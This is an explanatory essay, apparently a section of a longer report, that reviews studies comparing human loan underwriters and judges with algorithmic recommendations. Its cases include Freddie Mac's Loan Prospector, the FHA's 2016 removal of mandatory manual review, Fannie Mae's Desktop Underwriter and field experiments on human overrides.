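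The New York judges had only a six-item checklist. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who, more like underwriters, received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The paper compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a preference for releasing more people would not by itself make a judge look worse than the algorithm. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

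The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to come from information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money troubles, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Underwriters work from documents and don't usually meet the applicant, so the share who can beat an algorithm could be quite different. But as with the judges, a staff-wide average would not show who they are.

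### Underwriters against Loan Prospector

Mortgage lending has one well-known test in which people and a model rated the same loans. Gates, Perry and Zorn published it in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), and Gates and colleagues reprinted the results in a 2003 Freddie Mac paper. The sample was nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender made in 1993 and 1994 and that Freddie Mac bought in 1995 as part of an affordable housing initiative. Human underwriters had rated each loan "accept" or "caution" without help from a model. The researchers later ran the loans through copies of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector (now called LPA) and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001.

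Borrowers received these loans regardless of the rating, so the outcomes are known for both kinds of disagreement. *Swap-ins* are loans that only the model would accept, and *swap-outs* are loans that only the underwriters would accept. The delinquency figures below are multiples of the sample average, so 0.21 means about a fifth of the average.

| Underwriters | Loan Prospector | 1995 version: share of loans | 1995 version: delinquency | 2000 version: share of loans | 2000 version: delinquency |
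|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept (swap-ins) | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Accept | Caution (swap-outs) | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

Where the 1995 model and human underwriters disagreed, the model was clearly more accurate. Loans that only the model accepted performed exactly as well as loans that both accepted, and loans that only the underwriters accepted performed slightly worse than loans that both rejected.

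The table also shows that, whatever the model's rating, the loans the underwriters accepted became delinquent slightly more often than the ones they cautioned against. The underwriters accepted 51.5 percent of the loans, 24.02 percent in agreement with the model and 27.5 percent against it. Weighting the two groups' delinquency figures by those shares gives (24.02 × 0.21 + 27.5 × 1.75) / 51.52, or 1.03. The same calculation for the loans they cautioned against gives 0.96.

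| Rater | Share accepted | Delinquency among accepts | Delinquency among cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.5% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 | 87.4% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The 1995 model accepted fewer loans than the underwriters, which gave it an advantage. But if it had matched their number by accepting some of its cautions at random, its accepts would still have had a delinquency rate of only about 0.40.

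The 2000 model accepted 87 percent of the loans, while the underwriters accepted 52 percent, and the loans the model accepted had a lower delinquency rate. A footnote on the statistical tests implies that about 10 percent of all the loans went 90 days late. On that basis, a rough estimate is that following the 2000 model instead of the underwriters would have meant lending to about 360 more households per 1,000 loans, with about eight more serious delinquencies.

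That result is impressive, but part of it comes from where Freddie Mac set the cutoff. If the 2000 version accepted everything that the 1995 version did, the loans it added went delinquent at about 1.2 times the average rate, or roughly one in eight, which made them riskier than the loans the underwriters accepted. The 2000 model's overall figure of 0.70 doesn't show this because the very safe loans pull it down. A lender might reasonably want to make the riskier loans, especially in an affordable housing programme, but a high acceptance rate reflects how much risk the lender will take as well as how accurate the model is. Almost all of the repayment period also fell within a long economic expansion, which favoured lenient standards.

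*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) suggests why experienced people did no better than chance. Underwriters in the early 1990s learned from older underwriters and handled borderline files by intuition. Defaults are rare, so no individual saw enough of them to work out, say, how much extra savings it takes to offset a bad credit record. An underwriter who approves 500 loans a year, 2 percent of which eventually fail, has ten failures from each year's loans to learn from, perhaps no two alike.

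Underwriters had also learned to rely on things that turned out not to matter much. Foote and colleagues report that DTI, one of the old knock-out ratios, added little to the new models' predictions. They quote a 1996 success story about Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and needed nearly 45 percent of it for mortgage payments. Many lenders would have refused her, but an automated system got her approved in three days. If the underwriters in the test marked down applicants like Beyler for their ratios alone, that could account for many of the swap-ins.

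### How far to trust the test

The three researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which owned Loan Prospector and had promised a senator that the system would outperform people. Inside Mortgage Finance reported at the time that the study could be pivotal for new class-action suits against Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. The researchers used Freddie Mac's own data, so the study is hard for outsiders to repeat. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but Freddie Mac had little reason to publish a study showing that people did better than its product.

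A sample of a thousand loans from one lender is small, with only about 100 bad loans at a 10 percent delinquency rate. In the 1995 comparison, around 50 of those were among the swap-outs and only four or five among the swap-ins, a difference too large to be luck. The evidence about the underwriters' skill is weaker. The true delinquency rate for their cautions could have been as much as three percentage points higher than the rate for their accepts, and a sample this small could have missed the difference. The underwriters may have had some skill, though far less than the model.

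The 2000 version also benefited from hindsight, because its developers could study how loans from the mid-1990s had turned out, possibly including these loans. The 1995 version is the fairer comparison, because Freddie Mac built it before most of the borrowers' payments were due, and it still outperformed the human underwriters by a wide margin.

A more serious problem is that the sample contains only loans that the lender made and Freddie Mac bought. If underwriters were excellent at spotting forged pay stubs, they would have rejected those applications at the start, and a test on the remaining loans would give them no credit for it. The model had no part in choosing the loans, so the sample does not hide its strengths in the same way. This biases the comparison against the underwriters by an unknown amount. It also means that the test measures how well underwriters weigh credit risk and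 provides almost no evidence of how well they check facts.

The underwriters never saw the model's recommendation, so they did not actually override it. The table shows what would have happened if they had seen it and kept to their own opinions. Among loans that the 1995 model marked "caution", the ones they would have approved did worse than the ones they would have rejected (1.75 against 1.52, a difference small enough to be chance). Among loans the model accepted, the ones they would have rejected did exactly as well as the rest. Such overrides would not have helped in either direction. But an underwriter who knows the recommendation may behave differently, for instance by stepping in only when she has found something unusual. The study cannot test that, or show whether a few of its underwriters were much better than the others.

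### A scorecard that was harder on lower-income applicants

A single-bank study from the same period seems to support the opposite conclusion. Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002), in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, examined 2,266 applications for home-improvement loans in one metropolitan area in 1996. These loans were unsecured, so the bank could not take the house if the borrower stopped paying. The bank used an ordinary credit score and a custom scorecard that added information such as income and time at the current address.

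The bank denied 41.7 percent of applicants. Collins and colleagues kept that rate fixed and asked who would have been denied under different rules, comparing applicants below the area's median income with those above it:

| Rule | Extra denials among lower-income applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 |
| Credit score alone | 11.4 |
| Custom scorecard alone | 30.8 |
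| "Judgemental" rule | 13.0 |

The custom scorecard was much harder on lower-income applicants than the "judgemental" rule in the table, which is a statistical model that Collins and colleagues fitted to the bank's decisions. No underwriter applied that rule. It uses the credit score, the number of major and minor blemishes on the credit record, and whether the applicant was already a customer. The gap arose largely because of the factors the custom scorecard used. When the researchers refitted the scorecard without three of its ten factors, among them income and the number of inquiries from finance companies, the gap fell from 24.7 points to 14.4.

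The bank's actual decisions are better evidence about human judgment, since staff had both scores and followed neither mechanically. The gap in those decisions was 23.5 points, narrower than the custom scorecard's and about twice as wide as the credit score's. Moving only about 31 approvals from higher-income to lower-income applicants, with the total number of denials fixed, would account for the entire difference from the scorecard.

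The pattern disappears near the cutoff, where overrides are most likely. Collins and colleagues looked separately at 444 applicants whose custom scores were slightly above the passing level in their exercise. The bank turned down 23.7 percent of the lower-income applicants in this group and 22.0 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Collins and colleagues could not obtain repayment records, so they could not tell whether the scorecard was rejecting good borrowers or bad ones. Their result is therefore compatible with the Freddie Mac test. A model can predict default better than people do and still deny more lower-income applicants, if income and the factors associated with it predict default on that kind of loan. One bank's scorecard is also weak evidence about Loan Prospector. When Gates and colleagues ran applications from 2002 through successive versions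 of that system, the share of lower-income households it accepted rose from 52 percent under the 1995 version to 83 percent under the 2002 version. The 2002 version accepted 90 percent of the other applicants.

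## What happened when the FHA required human review, dropped it and partly restored it?

In August 2016 the FHA stopped requiring a full human assessment of some of its riskiest borrowers when its model had already accepted them. Lending to borrowers with low scores grew by about a tenth, and researchers found no clear sign that comparable borrowers fell behind on payments more often. Unlike the Freddie Mac test, which covered only loans that underwriters had approved, this change produced repayment records for some borrowers whom the old process would have kept out.

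### The rule from 2013 to the present

The 2013 rule required a human assessment and extra paperwork for borrowers like Paul Kovac, with a credit score below 620 and a DTI above 43 percent. HUD allows simpler paperwork on loans that TOTAL accepts, but it withdrew this option for this group. The whole process can take several weeks, according to Gao, Yi and Zhang's *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, the main study of what followed.

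The rule made little difference at first because FHA loans to people with credit scores below 620 were already rare after the financial crisis. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the way the FHA judged lenders' performance. In August 2015 the FHA introduced a supplementary measure that made such loans less likely to harm a lender's standing. The review requirement therefore mattered mainly in the year or so before the FHA removed it, probably to widen access to credit.

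The FHA installed the third version of TOTAL in 2012 and made no major change to TOTAL itself during the period that Gao and colleagues studied. An application like Kovac's that had to go to manual underwriting in July 2016 could therefore keep its Accept in September with the same facts and the same formula.

The FHA partly restored human review in March 2019. The FHA (2019) gave four days' notice that TOTAL would again send some loans with several risk factors to manual underwriting. It cited an average credit score of 670 in fiscal 2018, the lowest since 2008. Almost a quarter of that year's home-purchase borrowers had DTIs above 50 percent, the highest share since 2000, and the share passed 28 percent in January 2019. The FHA said dropping the 2013 rule had contributed to the growth in higher-risk loans and that continuing to insure them without changes would hurt its insurance fund.

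The FHA estimated that the new version would affect 40,000 to 50,000 loans a year. Analysts quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019) expected that many of the flagged loans would never receive FHA insurance, so a referral to a human underwriter would often amount to a refusal. Yet Gao and colleagues find that the 2019 change had only a small effect on the number of loans to borrowers with scores below 620 and DTIs above 43 percent. The FHA's notice gave no cutoffs but mentioned the growing overlap between scores below 640 and DTIs above 50 percent, so the revised rule may have targeted a somewhat different group.

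The 2019 version still appears to be in force, though perhaps not for much longer. Inman's *FHA Builds Record Reserves Against A Gathering Storm* (2026) reported in January that the administration was considering tighter underwriting for borrowers with multiple risk factors. Loans to these borrowers made up 8.4 percent of the total and defaulted at higher rates than others.

The fund that the FHA was worried about in 2019 is now healthy. Its capital ratio, roughly its net worth divided by the value of the loans it insures, was 10.29 percent at the end of September 2026, against a legal minimum of 2 percent, according to *Mortgage Groups Press FHA To Cut Insurance Premiums As Fund Stays Strong* (EconoTimes, 2026). However, its reserves fell over the year, according to *Trade groups renew calls for FHA insurance premium cuts* (Kingsley, 2026). The fund's health is weak evidence that premiums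 on the risky loans cover the losses on them, since premiums from safer borrowers can make up a shortfall.

### Measuring the extra lending

Gao and colleagues studied FHA home-purchase loans made in the year before and the year after August 2016. They took credit scores, DTIs and repayment records from Ginnie Mae and matched them to HMDA records to add each borrower's race and income. The matched sample had about 705,000 loans. They compared borrowers with scores below 620, the treated group, with a control group of higher-scoring borrowers, whom the rule had never covered.

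In the raw data, 8 to 9 percent of loans to low-score borrowers had DTIs above 43 percent before August 2016. That share reached 23 percent within two months and nearly 37 percent within five. The share among borrowers with higher scores did not change suddenly.

The share of high-DTI loans can rise without more people getting mortgages. Under the old rule, Kovac could have avoided manual underwriting by cutting his monthly debt payments from $2,700 to $2,580, perhaps by choosing a cheaper house. Many borrowers seem to have done something similar, because loans clustered at a DTI of exactly 43 percent. After the rule ended, some such borrowers took out larger loans.

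To separate new borrowers from larger loans, Gao and colleagues estimated how many low-score loans there would have been at each DTI if the rule had stayed. They assumed that it had no effect on loans with DTIs of 35 percent or less, and used the number of those loans as a yardstick for each group:

expected low-score ratio after = low-score ratio before + (high-score ratio after − high-score ratio before)

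Each ratio is a group's number of loans at a particular DTI divided by its number at 35 percent or less. Suppose there were 60 low-score loans at a DTI of 45 percent for every 1,000 at or below 35 percent before the change. If the high-score figure rose from 200 to 210 per 1,000 after the change, the predicted low-score figure would also rise by 10, to 70. If the actual low-score figure were 150, the estimated effect of ending the rule would be the other 80 loans per 1,000.

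Adding up the differences across all DTIs above 35 percent gives a 10.3 percent increase in the number of loans to low-score borrowers, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. For every 100 loans that would have been made anyway, there were about 19 more with DTIs above 43 percent and nearly nine fewer with DTIs between 35 and 43 percent. Most of the borrowers missing from the lower range had taken larger loans instead.

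The estimate held up when Gao and colleagues moved the 35 percent boundary slightly, and they found no effect when they pretended the rule had ended a year earlier. They estimated an increase of 8.1 percent with a larger set of Ginnie Mae loans that they did not need to match to HMDA.

If anything, the 10.3 percent estimate may be too low. The method implies that, with the rule still in place, high-DTI loans would have grown from under a tenth of low-score lending to about a fifth, because such loans were becoming more common among other borrowers. That is a lot of growth to expect when each one would still have needed weeks of manual underwriting.

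### Whether the new borrowers fell behind

A borrower counts as delinquent in the study if they fall 90 days behind within two years. That happened to 5.9 percent of all borrowers in the sample, about 12 percent of those with low scores, and 14 percent of those with both low scores and high DTIs.

Comparing the last group before and after August 2016 would not be enough, because the economy might have changed, or lenders might have begun to treat low-score borrowers differently for other reasons. Gao and colleagues therefore used a *triple difference*, which works in three steps:

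1. Take the change in delinquency among high-DTI borrowers with low scores, and subtract the change among high-DTI borrowers with higher scores.
2. Do the same for borrowers with DTIs between 35 and 43 percent.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.

The first step removes the effect of anything that touched all high-DTI borrowers, such as a change in the economy. The third removes the effect of anything that touched low-score borrowers whatever their DTI. The remainder should be the effect of the rule. The calculation also adjusts for score, DTI, loan size and income, and its fullest version adjusts for county and lender as well.

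Delinquency fell by about half a percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Gao and colleagues got similar results when they counted borrowers 30 or 60 days behind. Simpler comparisons of low-score and higher-score borrowers over three, four and five years also showed no significant rise, even though the longest period ran into the pandemic. Delinquency also did not rise in the counties where unemployment had worsened most.

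The estimate's margin of error also allows for a rise of about two percentage points. Gao and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the low-score, high-DTI loans made after the change would not have been in that category under the old rule. If the average for the whole category rose by two points and the other borrowers were no riskier than before, the rate for the added borrowers must have been about four points higher, at 18 percent instead of 14. The study makes a large deterioration unlikely, but it can't rule out one of that size.

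Still, the borrowers whom TOTAL accepted after August 2016 repaid about as well as those whom underwriters had assessed in full. This is some evidence that the required reviews were not weeding out bad risks. If underwriters had been approving the safer half of these applicants and refusing the rest, delinquency should have jumped once the rest could get loans with only the model's approval.

### What the FHA actually removed

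Underwriters still had a role in these loans in 2016. The guide to TOTAL that the FHA filed that year required an underwriter to assess the appraisal whatever the model's result, and held the lender accountable for following FHA rules. Someone also had to check Kovac's pay stubs, and would have found out if he had lost his job. Applications that TOTAL referred because of their risk still went to manual underwriting.

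Lenders still had people verify the file, but an underwriter no longer had to decide for herself whether an applicant the model had accepted was a good risk, justify that decision with a documented strength, and sign for it. The study therefore measures what happened when the FHA stopped requiring that judgement. It doesn't support removing the people who verify the file.

The episode also isn't a clean comparison between underwriters and a model. Many applicants in this group probably never had a careful human assessment under the old rule, because lenders found the process slow and risky and turned them away, or loan officers steered them to a cheaper house. Part of the extra lending came from ending a requirement that limited lending regardless of how good the underwriters were.

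### Why lenders approved more

Gao and colleagues consider four explanations. The recorded data might already contain nearly everything useful about these borrowers, so a further review added little. Lenders might have feared that the FHA would blame them for loans that rested on their own judgement. Underwriters might have been too busy to handle the files. Or the lower cost might have attracted new lenders.

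The evidence counts against the last two explanations. If busy underwriters had been limiting lending, it should have grown most where lenders faced the fastest growth in applications, but it grew by 4.6 percent in those markets and by 11.8 percent in the others. After the change, 394 new lenders made about a fifth of the low-score, high-DTI loans, and 224 lenders already in the market made the rest.

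Denial rates also fell for the applicants most likely to have benefited, including when Gao and colleagues compared applications to the same lender. The lenders were making different decisions, not just processing more applications. This evidence is indirect because the public HMDA data from those years don't include credit scores or DTIs. The researchers estimated the DTIs and used the share of people in each county with scores below 620 in place of applicants' own scores.

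Fear of blame is a plausible explanation because the government was suing lenders over FHA loans that had gone bad, and a lender could point to TOTAL's Accept in its defence. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing banks with nonbank lenders, assuming that banks worry more about regulators. Lending grew by 13.0 percent at banks and 9.1 percent at nonbanks. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

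Lenders' fear of blame and the adequacy of the recorded data may both help explain these results. A lender that fears blame will refuse good borrowers, so removing that fear can account for the extra loans. The delinquency rate would not have stayed steady if human reviewers had been catching serious risks that TOTAL missed, so the reviews must have added little to the data the model already had, at least for most of these borrowers.

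### How the FHA and the researchers can both be right

The FHA said that dropping the rule added risk to its fund. Gao and colleagues found no detectable increase in risk among borrowers with the same score and DTI. Both can be true, because the FHA's claim is about its whole portfolio, not borrowers of a given type.

Suppose an insurer has 900 borrowers with moderate DTIs, of whom 10 percent fall behind, and 100 with high DTIs, of whom 14 percent do. Then 104 of the 1,000 fall behind, or 10.4 percent. If the insurer takes on another 300 high-DTI borrowers, of whom 14 percent also fall behind, the total becomes 146 of 1,300, or 11.2 percent. The overall rate rises because a larger share of the borrowers have high DTIs, even though neither group has become riskier.

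Gao and colleagues did this calculation with the FHA's own loans for the year after the change:

| | Delinquency if the rule had stayed | Delinquency without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with scores below 620 | 12.45% | 12.92% |
| All borrowers in the sample | 5.76% | 5.85% |

They estimate that the FHA would have to raise its annual premium by about 0.018 percentage points to cover the difference, or $36 a year on a $200,000 loan. The increase is small because many other borrowers would share the cost. If the cost were spread over only the additional lending, it would come to 1.65 percent a year, or $3,300 on a loan of that size.

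The calculation assumes that delinquency at each DTI stayed the same. If the added borrowers were somewhat more likely to fall behind on payments, as the margin of error allows, the cost would be higher. Late payments are also an imperfect guide to the fund's losses, which depend on how many borrowers lose their homes and what those homes then sell for.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on more than its effect on the fund. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gains to new borrowers probably exceed the cost to everyone else, but they warn that the reverse could be true if people underestimate their chance of default and the harm a foreclosure would do them. Roughly one in seven of the low-score, high-DTI borrowers fell seriously behind within two years, while most of the others presumably benefited from having the house.

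The FHA's 2019 notice reports scores and DTIs but no default rates, so it is not evidence against the study's finding. It also doesn't show how much of the drift came from dropping the rule. Borrowers with scores below 620 made up 7.5 percent of the home-purchase loans that Gao and colleagues studied, and more than 13 percent of all FHA-insured loans in the last quarter of 2018. The second figure includes refinancing, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, a 10 percent increase in lending to this group would raise its share only from 7.5 percent to a little over 8 percent. The effect may have grown after the first year, but other causes must have contributed a good deal.

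### Who received the extra loans

The extra lending went mostly to White, Hispanic and higher-income borrowers. The table gives the growth in loans to low-score borrowers in each group, with higher and lower income measured against the local median:

| Borrowers | Growth in lending | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 10.8% | ±3.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.9% | ±8.4 |
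| Black | 1.4% | ±7.8 |
| Higher income | 13.6% | ±3.7 |
| Lower income | 3.8% | ±4.9 |

The estimate for Black borrowers is imprecise, and the true figure could be well above 1.4 percent or below zero. Income doesn't seem to explain the gap, because among higher-income borrowers, lending grew by 13.4 percent for White borrowers and 3.7 percent for Black borrowers. Delinquency did not rise significantly in any of the groups.

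Part of the gap may come from the model's inputs. TOTAL does not use race, but if Black applicants with low scores also had weaker records in other respects, fewer of them would have received an Accept once the rule was gone. Gao and colleagues also suggest that lenders afraid of discrimination suits may already have been reviewing Black applicants more leniently, which would have left less room for improvement. They acknowledge there is little evidence for this.

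They then built a mathematical model of borrowers' choices to estimate how much of the gap came from lenders and how much from borrowers. In that model, the share of people who could qualify for a high-DTI loan rose by 61 percent among Black borrowers and by 115 percent among White borrowers. This difference in access explained about a third of Black borrowers' weaker response. The rest came from lower take-up, perhaps because Black borrowers lacked money for a down payment or had not heard of the change.

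That split is best treated as a rough guess. It depends on assumptions about how people choose the size of their loans. In the paper's comparison of the model with the data, the figure for borrowers' overall response to the rule change is also −1.928, far from its target of 0.103. The gap may come from a misprint or a difference in units, but this comparison is the main check on whether the model describes these borrowers.

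Gao and colleagues also used credit-bureau records to study where people moved. They estimate that people who got FHA mortgages because of the change ended up in school districts rated one to two points higher on a ten-point scale. That would be a large benefit if true, but the estimate relies on people with low credit scores in 2015 becoming 0.19 percentage points more likely to take out an FHA mortgage in a given year, compared with an average of about 0.34 percent for everyone. A rule change that increased low-score lending by a tenth could hardly have caused all of that increase. Some of those people had probably repaired their credit after 2015.

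### Nancy Wallace's doubts

Wallace (2024), a finance professor at Berkeley, discussed an earlier version of the paper at a Philadelphia Fed conference, in slides that share its title, *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*. She called the paper excellent and its measurement of the change credible, and she agreed that better efficiency and less fear of regulators appeared to drive the results. Her doubts are mostly about the scorecard and who benefits.

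Outsiders don't know exactly how TOTAL works, which data the FHA used to build it, or what kinds of mistakes it makes. Wallace suggests that a newer kind of model may rate some groups of borrowers as riskier than older methods did. This uncertainty matters little for the estimate of total lending, because TOTAL stayed the same before and after August 2016. It matters more for the racial gap, because a scorecard that underrated creditworthy Black applicants would produce the same pattern as one that rated them correctly. Flat delinquency can't show which kind of scorecard TOTAL is, because delinquency rates don't include people who still did not get loans.

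Wallace also thinks the study leaves out important features of the loans, such as fees, and that lenders may charge some groups more. Her slides show nonbank lenders charging Latino borrowers higher fees than White borrowers. Higher fees may well be a problem in their own right, but they are unlikely to explain the pattern here, because lending to Hispanic borrowers grew as fast as lending to White borrowers.

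### A similar change inside Fannie Mae's software

In July 2017 Fannie Mae lifted a restriction unrelated to human review. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, explains that Desktop Underwriter had contained undisclosed extra hurdles for some applicants. Fannie Mae added them because lenders had often misreported incomes and debts before the financial crisis, sometimes fraudulently, so it could not reliably work out how DTI related to default. Once data quality improved, it removed the hurdles and relied on the statistical assessment alone.

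Until then, about half of applications with DTIs above 45 percent had received a favourable recommendation, roughly half the rate for other applications. Afterwards the two rates were similar.

Using confidential figures on how much lenders in each county used DU, Rahman compared approval rates in heavy-use and light-use counties before and after the update. In a county that used only DU, the approval rate would have risen by five percentage points. At DU's actual market share, the gain was 2.3 points, about a quarter of the total increase in approval rates over the period. Loans with high DTIs did not become significantly more likely to go delinquent within two years, compared with loans below the threshold.

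Fannie Mae's results resembled the FHA's, even though Fannie Mae changed only its software and not the underwriters' role. Both had added a blunt restriction on high-DTI borrowers to a statistical model, and lifting it produced more loans without a detectable rise in delinquency. This suggests that the FHA result may be due as much to the crudeness of the 43 percent line as to any weakness in human judgement.

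Approval rates rose more in areas with more non-White borrowers after Fannie Mae's update, whereas the FHA's change did little for Black borrowers. These findings don't contradict each other, because Rahman compared areas rather than individual applicants, and Fannie Mae's borrowers generally have stronger credit than the FHA's. But they make it hard to argue that giving more weight to a model's recommendation always helps or always harms minority borrowers.

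Rahman also found that the update raised approvals less in counties with more loan officers per applicant, and more where lenders let people complete the whole application without dealing with anyone. Loan officers may already have been helping good applicants get approved before the update, by gathering information that the software lacked or by using manual underwriting. But counties with many loan officers may differ from others in ways that Rahman could not measure, and he did not observe what the loan officers knew.

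## Do loan officers know things that a model does not?

A loan officer can know things about an applicant that are missing from the data the model receives. Economists call this *soft information*, and it is the best reason for letting anyone overrule a model. For example, Paul Kovac's credit report shows that he paid several bills late one spring, but not that he was in hospital at the time. His pay stubs show that he earns $6,000 a month, but not whether his new employer is growing or about to close.

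The argument holds even if the model is excellent. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the data and ten of them will default. The best a model can do is give each one a 10 percent chance of default. An underwriter makes calls and learns that half the applicants once fell behind because of a short illness, and the other half for no clear reason. If 4 percent of the first half default and 16 percent of the second, she can tell lower risks from higher ones, which no algorithm could do using the original data. She might also learn that an applicant's income is about to stop, or that a debt on his credit report belongs to someone else with the same name.

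### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of such knowledge in 1954. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula is sound, but a broken leg is decisive and too rare for the formula's designer to have allowed for it.

Meehl still preferred formulas for most predictions. He later argued, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that people who are free to make exceptions make too many, so their bad corrections outnumber their good ones.

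Suppose a model accepts 1,000 applicants. Ten have a hidden problem that makes default certain, and the other 990 will repay. An underwriter spots eight of the ten, but she also thinks she sees a problem in 5 percent of the others. She denies 58 people, 50 of whom would have repaid. If a bad loan costs the lender $60,000 and a good one earns it $5,000, as in the earlier example, the lender still ends up about $230,000 better off than if it had followed the model. If she is instead wrong about 10 percent of the good applicants, she turns away 99 of them and the lender ends up $15,000 worse off. An underwriter with real knowledge can therefore do harm by being too suspicious, and she will wrongly deny many applicants before her overrides lose the lender money.

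*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on how people use this freedom. Human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together, and their joint decisions were better than those of either alone. Lu explains in an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as Meehl would have expected.

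The experiment also varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing those factors hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them disagree in the right cases, typically when the factors seemed inconsistent with one another. Evaluators could therefore make some of their best corrections without necessarily knowing anything the algorithm did not. According to Lu, the corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar result from an Asian microloan company, where evaluators improved when they had both plentiful data and an explanation of the machine's assessment.

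### When underwriters work at a distance

The largest direct test of underwriters against software comes from car loans. In 2013, one of the ten largest US auto lenders introduced an automated system and randomly assigned each application either to it or to a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) examines about 2 million of these applications, which came from 4,000 dealerships and led to about 140,000 loans.

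The machine's loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default than the underwriters' loans, a reduction of 6.8 percent. This implies that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so these were risky borrowers. Profitability was 26.4 percent on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the machine's.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Jansen and colleagues report that underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that underwriters fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. If soft information had mattered here, the underwriters should have done best on thin or confusing files. The lender was buying these loans from dealers, who had met the customers. The underwriters generally had not, so they had little extra information to help them with the harder loans.

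Some of the gap came from incentives rather than knowledge. The lender restricted loans above 125 percent of the car's value and charged more for them. Its underwriters, who had to outbid other lenders for each loan, offered low rates to risky borrowers just under that threshold. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Incentives to win business also distorted mortgage decisions during the subprime boom.

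The comparison is not perfectly even. Gao and colleagues note that the machine approved fewer applications, which by itself would tend to reduce defaults. But stricter standards for credit scores and debt ratios can't explain the gap, because it grew to 2.1 points when Jansen and colleagues compared loans with similar recorded features. The machine also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which accounts for some of the extra profit. Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to forecast how they would end, but the results were nearly the same for the roughly 19,000 they could follow to the end.

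A model can also help a lender be more generous. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimates that credit scoring raised profits at another large auto finance company by about $1,000 a loan. Roughly half of that came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering better loans to safer ones.

### When lenders know their borrowers

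Suppliers often lend to business customers by letting them pay some weeks after delivery. A supplier that takes orders from a customer every week may see trouble coming well before it appears in any database. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether such knowledge improves on a model. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers and recommends a credit limit for each.

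In November 2018 Credit2B gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider that let them move the recommended limit up or down, and told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw only the recommendation. Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommended limits than before, but they did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

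Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 percent more among customers of the lenders with the slider. The improvement was concentrated in private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, which suggests that human knowledge helped where public information was scarcest. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with a social media account.

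The slider made late payment worse among customers who bought from many suppliers. The lenders may have accepted that risk to win sales, since these customers' orders grew 68 percent more than those of the other group. If so, they were pursuing sales, which the model did not measure, rather than misjudging credit risk.

The experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, so it did not test people against a machine. Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, and the average loan differed from the recommended limit by 62 percent. Two months is also a short time, Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, and the researchers had not registered in advance which kinds of customer they would compare. The finding about social media is plausible but needs to be replicated.

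At a small-business lender in China, loan officers made the credit decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back and let them make the final decisions. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, which made it harder to cover high risks by charging more, and competition was pushing it to lend to a wider range of borrowers.

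*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of these loans. Each officer saw the recommendation, spent about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and a colleague who had handled the application, and wrote down the reasons for the decision. The paper estimates that the officers' changes added an average of 0.2 percent of the loan amount to profit, but reduced profit on 43 percent of the loans.

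The officers' contribution varied with the circumstances. The table converts some of the study's results into percentage points of the loan amount:

| Circumstance | Difference in the officers' contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.46 |
| The officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
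| The officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| The borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

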